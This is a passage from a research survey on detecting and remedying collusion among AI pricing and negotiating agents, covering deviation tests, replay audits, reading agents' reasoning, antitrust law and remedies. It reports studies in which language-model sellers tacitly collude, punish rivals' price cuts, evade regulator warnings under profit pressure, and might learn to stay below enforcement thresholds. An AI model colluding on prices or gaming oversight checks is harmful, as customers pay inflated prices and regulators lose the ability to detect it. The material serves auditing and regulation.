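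### Response to a deliberate deviation

A high price may result from a threat of retaliation, habit or a misreading of the market. To tell these apart, an auditor has to find out how a seller would react to a price cut that nobody has made. Tran and Yu do this by copying a running market, including every agent's history and notes, and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. Both versions use the same random seeds, so nearly all later differences between them come from the cut.

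Tran and Yu calculate two numbers. The first is the rival's response, which is how far its next price falls below its price in the undisturbed market, divided by the size of the cut. If both sellers charge 1.81 and the auditor forces one of them down to 1.63, a rival that moves to 1.63 has a response of 1, and a rival that moves to 1.75 has a response of 0.33. A response of 0.29 to 0.44 is normal even without any intention to punish, because a seller that only maximises its current profit also follows a cut by that much. The second number is the total gain from cutting over that round and the next four to eight. They count a high price as enforced if the response is clearly above the normal range and the cut doesn't raise the seller's total profit over those rounds.

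| Sellers | Profit index | Rival's response | Did a cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.86 | 1.30 | No |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copied its last price | 0.96 | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercut it | 0.96 | 1.00 | No |
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 0.27 | 1.01 | Unclear |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted only | 0.18 | 0.23 | Unclear |

The two trained Qwen agents earned the same profits when paired with copies of themselves, so an auditor who looked only at profits could not have told them apart. Only one of them punished a price cut, and that result appeared in just four of nine training runs. Of the nine prompted pricing agents in the study, GPT-5.2 was the only one that punished price cuts, and only two of its eight sessions had cartel-like prices.

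Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, found that a seller's price cut after being undercut is not reliable evidence of punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers, then switched off learning and forced one seller in each pair to undercut the other. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in nearly all pairs prices then returned to where they had been. But when they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices would have returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so their return was not evidence of punishment followed by forgiveness.

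The forced one-round price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, but this doesn't establish deterrence, because a seller that planned its best deviation over many rounds would have gained 17.5% on average. Matching sellers from different training runs lowered the collusion index, which is based on prices here, from 0.67 to 0.13. The high prices apparently depended on what each pair had learned together, rather than on a punishment rule that each seller would apply to any partner.

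Both studies find that Q-learning sellers respond to a price cut by cutting their own prices, and that a brief cut usually loses money. They differ on whether to call this punishment. Auditors should therefore force price rises as well as cuts, try deviations that last several rounds, and swap partners. Finding the best deviation is feasible for a Q-learning seller, which can be in only 225 situations, but not for a language model whose situation is a long text.

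How long the auditor follows the market also matters, because prices can be slow to return to a high level. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) allows for this by comparing the deviator's profits over 100 rounds with its profits had there been no deviation. Results can also differ between markets of the same kind. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found evidence of punishment in two of three simulated electricity markets, while in the third the deviator kept its gain.

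A deviation test is also useful when agents are stuck in an outcome that is bad for them. An operator can force one of two hare hunters to hunt stag for a few rounds. If its partner follows, changing one agent can be enough to move the pair to hunting stag. If the partner keeps hunting hare, the operator will have to change both agents.

### Replay with one element changed

An auditor can test whether something in an agent's history caused its behaviour by returning to a saved moment, changing only that part of the history, and letting the agents continue. Cahyono's memory deletions worked this way. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that causal claims should rest on such a test. A person or model that only reads the finished log can't distinguish what caused a failure from what happened alongside it.

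An auditor can repair errors in an agent's history, attribute the same text to a different source, replace the history with neutral text of the same length, or insert an error that never happened. In an experiment on repeated social dilemmas, replacing real rounds in an 80-round record with invented cooperative ones raised one model's cooperation rate from 6.9% to 97.4%.

A language model's choices are partly random, so one replay is weak evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore runs each version many times and compares the distributions of outcomes. One version changes nothing and only redraws the agent's choice, which shows how much of the variation is due to chance. If agents cooperate about half the time, then with 100 independent replays of each version, the difference in cooperation rates between two versions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and detecting smaller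 effects requires more replays.

The saved state also has to be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments in a test where tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the random number generator's position in its sequence. Once they saved that too, every copy matched the original run. They would have missed the error if they had compared the copies only with each other or looked only at the final score, which was the same in every case.

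With hosted models, exact replay may be impossible. When Tran and Yu ran identical copies of a market without any deviation, models they ran on their own servers gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, while models they accessed through OpenAI's API did so in only 23% to 45%. This noise doesn't favour either version, but it means an auditor needs more runs. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that even a complete text log isn't enough to reconstruct irreversible actions or outside services that change.

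An auditor who changes an agent's history but keeps its environment fixed measures only the effect of what the agent reads. For example, deleting the record of overuse from the energy agents' histories leaves the reserve low. To measure the whole effect of the overuse, the auditor would have to rerun the interaction from a point before it happened.

### Reading the agents' reasoning

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, so a regulator might hope to detect collusion by reading it. Lee and Park tested a version of this idea on nine models. For each model, they extracted the causal links the agents mentioned, such as the rival's price affecting their own, and compared them with the relationships in the price data. They also compared each seller's stated attitude, competitive or cooperative, with its actual price relative to its rival's.

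| Two sellers | Profit index | Match between stated and actual causes (1 is perfect) | Gap between stated and actual attitude (0 is none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

GPT-5 described the causes of its prices most accurately and still earned well above the Nash profit. Across all nine models, the profit index was not significantly related to the accuracy of the stated causes. A regulator who investigated only agents with misleading explanations would therefore have missed some of the sellers with the highest profits. With three sellers, all three proprietary models again earned more than the Nash profit, although their indices fell to between 0.19 and 0.36.

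The Claude models, however, described cooperative intentions and priced accordingly, and Lee and Park accept that a regulator could have identified the coordination from the models' reasoning alone. None of the open-weight models used cooperative language, and most of them earned less than the Nash profit. The assumption that harmful agents give unfaithful explanations did not hold in this study. The measure of attitude is also coarse. It counts a seller as cooperative when it charges more than its rival did in the previous round, so two sellers that both keep charging the monopoly price count as neutral.

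Other evidence suggests treating the reasoning as a lead to follow up. The experiment that planted sentences about price wars in GPT-4's plans showed that such text can influence an agent's prices. Garra concludes from that experiment that regulators may need to examine instructions and reasoning as well as prices and code. But in Tran and Yu's study, most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. If an agent writes that undercutting would provoke its rival, an auditor has a good reason to run a deviation test on that rival.

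### Who can see what

No single party normally holds all the data needed for these measures. The right-hand column lists the data each party would have to keep for someone to apply the measures later.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of an agent | Its own agent's prompts, history, notes, reasoning, costs and sales | The full input and action for each round, the probabilities of alternatives, the cost entered, the model version and settings, and snapshots for replay |
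| Platform, such as an online marketplace | All sellers' prices and sales, but not their costs or prompts | Prices and sales by seller and time, and changes to its own rules |
| Model provider | Text that many firms send to its models, often without knowing which of them compete | Model versions, sampling settings and any seeds, and access to old versions for replay |
| Regulator | Public prices, and whatever the law lets it demand | Its benchmarks, assumed cost ranges and test procedures |

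An operator can calculate its own agent's regret but would need the platform's data to estimate the loss to customers. A platform could compute a profit index if it knew costs. A provider is in a good position to notice that competing firms use the same model, but reading their text for this purpose raises confidentiality problems.

Records should identify the agent behind each action, because totals and averages can hide which agent changed its behavior. An average price of 1.70 could come from two sellers that both charge 1.70, or from one charging the monopoly price and another charging close to the Nash price. Lee and Park note that tests on market-wide outcomes may reveal a problem without linking it to any particular agent. In cases like Shaki and colleagues' heist example, where any provider could be responsible for a deviation, the records also have to show which provider's model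 each agent used.

### Competition law

US antitrust law generally requires evidence of an agreement between firms. As Hartline and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as not in itself unlawful, and a federal appeals court took the same view in a 2015 case about text-message prices. One reason is that courts struggle to find a remedy, since they can forbid firms to make a deal but can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Courts may infer an agreement from parallel prices only with further evidence that the firms did not act independently. EU law similarly prohibits agreements and concerted practices but allows a firm to adapt on its own to what its rivals do.

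Two firms whose separate agents settle on a high price may therefore break no law, even if a deviation test shows that each would punish the other. The legal position is different when competitors use a common service. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. In November 2025 the department and RealPage proposed a settlement that would restrict the software's use of competitors' recent private data.

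California went further in 2025 by amending its antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, through Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. The amendment prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. A common pricing algorithm is a method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or other terms. The amendment also makes lawsuits easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. It doesn't ban high prices that arise without an agreement or coercion, so it probably wouldn't cover sellers whose agents merely react to each other's public prices.

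The regret audit would close part of this gap, because a regulator could fail a seller without proving an agreement. Hartline and colleagues describe it as a *per se* rule, which prohibits a practice without examining its effects in each case. Deciding which costs are plausible would still require a fuller look at the market, which US lawyers call the *rule of reason*. The audit is a proposal, and neither California's amendment nor the Sherman Act requires sellers to keep the records needed for it.

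### Official guidance

Guidance on systems of interacting agents is more recent and has no legal force. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a report written for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, dated 10 August 2026. It is meant for organisations, policymakers and researchers, makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the government to act.

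Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance the agents share. Under *singular governance*, one organisation controls every agent. Under *federated governance*, several organisations use a shared environment with agreed rules. In *open environments*, agents meet through public infrastructure with no central authority. A single organisation is less able to apply controls in each setting than in the one before.

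Which measures can be used depends on who controls the agents. A firm that runs all the agents in a warehouse can save the state of the entire system, force deviations and replay them. Firms that share a marketplace could agree to log the same data and give the platform or an auditor access to it, though they have little reason to volunteer if their agents keep prices high. On the open internet, an operator can record its own agent's side of each encounter and test how others respond to it, but it can't copy the other agents' memories or calculate their payoffs. For risks that no existing organisation can control, Reid and colleagues describe the gap and let policymakers decide whether to intervene.

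## Changing the conditions that hold a bad outcome in place

An operator or regulator can end a bad pattern by changing the agents' instructions, their payoffs, who takes part, whether they can talk, or the rules that bind them all. Each change addresses a different cause. A new prompt can break a habit without changing the incentives. A fine changes the incentives but may not help agents that fail to look ahead. Most of these changes can also do harm, because what helps teammates cooperate often helps sellers keep prices high.

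### New instructions

Rewording the prompt is the easiest remedy to apply. It is most likely to work when the agents' own view of the situation sustains the pattern, as when sellers avoid price cuts out of caution. Garra tested a warning to two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers in the standard market that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise lasting high prices. Of two stronger remedies, one subtracted a penalty from profits and the other added a third seller that priced at random.

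The table shows average prices over the last 50 of 300 rounds, with seven runs for each combination of remedy and prompt. The index is calculated from prices and is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. With two sellers, the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. When the random seller is present, the Nash price for the two agents is 1.39 and the monopoly price is 1.56.

| | Profit prompt: price | Index | Runs above Nash | Undercutting prompt: price | Index | Runs above Nash |
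|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 | 1.40 | −0.17 | 2 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 | 1.45 | −0.04 | 4 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 | 1.43 | −0.09 | 2 |
| Random entrant | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 | 1.29 | −0.57 | 0 |

With the profit prompt, the warning more than halved the index, but six of seven runs stayed above the Nash price. Even without a remedy, these sellers were further from monopoly pricing than the GPT-4 agents in the study that Garra reproduced. The remedies therefore had less collusion to correct and might be less effective against sellers that collude more strongly.

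Other text in the prompt can also weaken a warning. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, had five GPT-4.1 sellers trade metal with five buyers. Sellers valued each lot at 80 and buyers at 100, so the competitive price was 90. When the sellers learned that an overseer was reading their messages and that they could lose their licences for colluding, the average price fell from 90.52 to 86.24. When they instead received a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor margins, it rose to 96.26. With both texts in the prompt, the average was 96.16, so the warning had almost no effect on sellers under pressure to make a profit.

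Banning collusion outright can also fail. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two firms that each choose how much of two products to make, and can collude by taking one product each. They scored collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe). Over 90 runs per condition, a ban in the prompt lowered the average score only from 3.10 to 3.02. For GPT-5 Mini, the score rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Yet Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that GPT-5 Mini responded to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion when setting prices.

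Adding text to agents' prompts can even make an outcome worse. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four models play a ten-round public goods game with punishment. Some groups first played a curriculum of three shorter games: a three-round Prisoner's Dilemma for two players, another for four, and a brief public goods game. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 summarised the strategic lesson in two or three sentences. These summaries were added to the agents' prompts, and the models' weights didn't change.

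Groups that had the full curriculum earned an average of 153.6 tokens per agent, 27.4% less than the 211.7 earned by groups that had none. Early defection makes sense in a very short game, but the agents carried this conclusion into a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. Madmoun and Lahlou found this pessimism about cooperation in 62% of the reasoning they classified. When they kept the same games but replaced the lessons with generic advice, average earnings rose to 251.1 tokens and the pessimism nearly disappeared. The harm therefore came from the lessons rather than the games themselves. Operators whose agents write their own notes should check that each lesson includes the conditions under which it applies.

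### Penalties that grow with the overcharge

A penalty removes the gain that makes a pattern attractive. Garra based the expected-damages remedy on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In that model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, but a fixed fine has no effect on it.

In each round $t$, the program calculates a seller's overcharge, $h_t = \max(0,\, p_t - p^N)\,q_t$, where $p_t$ is its price, $p^N$ the Nash price and $q_t$ the number of units sold. It adds this to a running total that slowly fades,

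$$X_t = 0.9\,X_{t-1} + 0.15\,h_t,$$

and subtracts $\phi_t X_t$ from the seller's profit. Here $\phi_t$ is the probability of detection. It starts at 2% and rises once the average index over the last 25 rounds exceeds 0.2, and it rises further after a sudden price increase.

If both sellers stay at the monopoly price, the probability of detection is 66%, and the penalty cuts each seller's profit from 0.337 to 0.174 per round, which is less than the 0.223 it would earn at the Nash price. At a price of 1.65, the penalty is only 0.02 and each seller keeps 0.269, so moderate collusion is still more profitable than Nash pricing. The agents' average price was 1.51, lower than this calculation would require.

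Garra didn't tell the agents about the penalty, and their notes didn't clearly show that they had worked it out. In Cahyono's code-checking experiment, by contrast, an unexplained penalty had no significant effect. One possible reason for the difference is that the pricing agents had hundreds of rounds to compare the profits from different prices.

The remedy is difficult to apply in practice mainly because the regulator has to know the Nash price, which depends on costs and demand. If its estimate is too low, it will penalise sellers that are competing normally. The remedy also targets incentives, so it is poorly suited to agents that already lose money by keeping to a bad pattern.

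### Adding or replacing participants

A stable high price depends on sellers expecting each other not to undercut it. Garra's random entrant doesn't react to the other sellers, so the two agents cannot coordinate with it. It doesn't price aggressively either, since it draws its price from between 1.43 and 1.52, around the old Nash price. Even so, both agents ended below the new Nash price in every run.

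Of the three remedies, only the entrant clearly reduced how much the agents wrote about price wars, from about 38 sentences per run to 11. Garra reports fewer such sentences under all three, but the count without a remedy appears to come from three times as many runs. However, prices below the Nash level may not be a sensible target, and a regulator can't easily create a real competitor.

Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers more systematically, mostly using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. They set an agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit.

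| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning seller | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when sellers differed in patience or data, but not when they differed in model size, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. The larger percentage for three sellers need not mean closer coordination, since the monopoly price in the standard market is 46% above the Nash price with three sellers and 31% above it with two.

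Mixing algorithms isn't a reliable remedy. In an earlier example, a language-model agent and a seller following a simple rule raised their prices together to the highest level allowed.

Adding participants does harm when cooperation is the good outcome. Large groups did much worse than small ones in simulations by Willis and colleagues, so a team that ought to cooperate should stay small. Replacing one agent can also end a pattern that memory sustains, but Cahyono found that the remaining agent often drew the newcomer into it while the reward continued.

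### A channel for messages

Messages help most when a better equilibrium exists and agents stay out of it only because they doubt that the others will join. Madmoun and Lahlou tested this with a four-player stag hunt. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. Otherwise, the stag hunters get nothing. Anyone who hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do. Stag is therefore worth choosing only if the chance that all three others will choose it exceeds 30%. If the others decide independently and are equally likely to choose stag, each must be at least 67% likely to do so.

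In a stag hunt, four different models never cooperated when they couldn't communicate. When each could broadcast one word before acting, the cooperation rate rose to 48.3%. Most messages in the cooperative rounds were "stag". Such a message is fairly credible because a model that hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, so it gains nothing by misleading them.

In groups made up of two pairs from the same model families, the cooperation rate was almost the same with messages (50.0%) as without them (52.2%). Madmoun and Lahlou report that payoffs in these groups became constant at 30 points. Three rounds of unanimous stag hunting would produce that total, but it doesn't fit a cooperation rate of 50%, so the result is hard to interpret.

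Communication is less useful when each player gains by breaking its word. Tewolde and colleagues point out that messages cannot resolve a one-shot social dilemma, because defecting remains the best choice whatever the players say. In Madmoun and Lahlou's public goods game with punishment, messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% of tokens but cut average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5. Each agent would have had 200 if nobody had contributed or punished. Agents that signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Contributions reached 100% when the multiplier was 4, which meant that agents got back the full value of each token they contributed.

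Talking can help sellers in a repeated market, even though a single round of pricing resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the sellers are patient, they have several possible equilibria, and their problem resembles the stag hunt. Suppose a seller with a discount factor of 0.5 chooses between always charging the Nash price and starting at the monopoly price with a grim-trigger threat. Starting high is better only if the seller thinks there is at least a 55% chance that its rival will do the same. A message can give the seller that confidence, just as the word "stag" does in the stag hunt, but customers, who have no part in the conversation, pay the higher prices that result.

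The metal market of Agrawal and colleagues shows some of this effect. When sellers could message each other, their reasoning showed more coordination and they asked for higher prices. The average trade price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, but the confidence intervals overlap. The sellers' total profit was lower with messages, so coordination did not clearly benefit them over the 30 rounds. Similarly, *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites evidence that human sellers who can talk keep colluding even where backward induction rules it out.

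An operator can let teammates communicate while blocking communication between competitors. Blocking it isn't a complete remedy, because sellers can still watch each other's public prices.

### Contracts, mediators and enforced rules

Institutions can make a promise binding or attach consequences to breaking it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, suppose both players sign a *contract* that requires anyone who defects against a cooperator to give that player 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 points instead of 5, while cooperating earns 3 whatever the other player does, so cooperating is always the best choice.

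A *mediator* chooses actions for players who delegate their decision to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then earns 3 if the other player does too, and never earns less than by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues compared such mechanisms in four social dilemmas with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The agents themselves proposed and voted on contracts and mediators. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, players changed partners every round but could see each other's records. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users switch to models that earn more.

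| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Here, selection favoured models that cooperated well, because the mechanisms made cooperation profitable. When nothing protects cooperators, selection usually favours defectors. Universal defection is still an equilibrium under every mechanism, so providing one does not guarantee that agents will use it. GPT-4o, for example, often failed to delegate and scored only 0.24 with a mediator. Contracts can also divide the gains unevenly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 under them, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14.

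The same tools would let sellers form a cartel, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about this risk. Against collusion, the rules have to come from someone outside the group. If breaking a rule brings a gain of $\Delta\pi$, detection has probability $p$ and the sanction costs $S$, then Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterrence is

$$pS \geq \Delta\pi.$$

In the standard pricing market, moving from the Nash price to the monopoly price raises each seller's profit by 0.115 per round. If the detection probability is 25%, the sanction must be at least 0.46 to offset that gain, or about two rounds of Nash profit.

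Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues enforced public rules in their two-product market with a program that looked for signs of market division in the firms' output. Penalties rose from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, then to temporary suspension, and firms could earn back good standing. The agents read their current status each round. The average collusion score was 1.82, compared with 3.10 without rules and 3.02 with the written ban. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs, from 50.0% without rules and 44.4% with the ban. All six combinations of models improved.

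The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines, so the rules didn't work by threat alone. It also checked for the same concentration and specialisation that the collusion score measures, so agents might learn to stay just below its thresholds. A lower score also doesn't measure how much buyers gained. If each firm makes one product more cheaply, pushing both firms to make both products could raise costs.

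### Choosing a remedy in three cases

When demand on the shared energy reserve is 1.2 times peak regrowth, patient selfish users would have preserved it, so the depletion that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues observed probably came from poor foresight. The operator should therefore first give the agents the missing calculation. The reserve regrows by at most 9.17 kWh per round, or 2.29 kWh per household, so each household has to switch off about 0.46 kWh of its demand to keep the reserve stable. The operator can put these figures in the prompt and replay a few saved runs.

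If the reserve still falls, a program should enforce the shares. It could cap withdrawals, or charge households more for energy beyond their share than it would cost them to switch off the same amount. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite Elinor Ostrom's finding that communities have preserved shared resources through monitoring and graduated sanctions. Any cap should shrink as the reserve falls, because regrowth slows and a cap fixed at peak regrowth could then let withdrawals exceed it.

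Suppose two negotiating firms keep splitting both issues evenly for 5 points each, although trading issues would give each of them 8. If a review of their offers shows that neither knows the other's priorities, a mediator could help where fines and tougher prompts won't. Each firm would privately give the mediator its values, and the mediator would propose the deal with the largest product of the firms' surpluses. If either firm refused, the even split would stand.

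A firm can still gain by lying under this arrangement. If the seller reports values of 6 and 4 instead of 2 and 8, the mediator gives it a sixth of the first issue and all of the second. The seller then gets 8.33 points and the buyer 6.67. If the buyer also lies and reports 4 and 6, the mediator gives each firm the issue it values less, worth only 2 points. Both would refuse, so the even split has to remain available. Tewolde and colleagues tested mediators only in simple dilemmas, so the firms should test this one on past deals first. If instructions to hold out turned out to be the cause, both firms would need to soften them at the same time.

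Suppose two sellers charge 1.79 in the standard pricing market, and a platform that runs both agents forces one to cut its price and finds that the other doesn't react. Habit is then a more likely cause of the high prices than fear of punishment. A seller that cut its price to 1.61 would raise its profit from 0.325 to 0.360 per round for as long as its rival kept charging 1.79. The platform can first try the summary design from the pricing experiments, or a prompt that encourages undercutting, and check whether prices fall. Both sellers will probably earn less once they compete, so they may not want the change to spread.

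If the test had shown that the rival punishes price cuts, new instructions would be less likely to work. The platform could then limit what sellers see of each other's prices, admit more sellers, or ask a regulator to consider penalties that grow with the overcharge. It should not give the sellers a shared target or a mediator, because they could use either to settle on the monopoly price.
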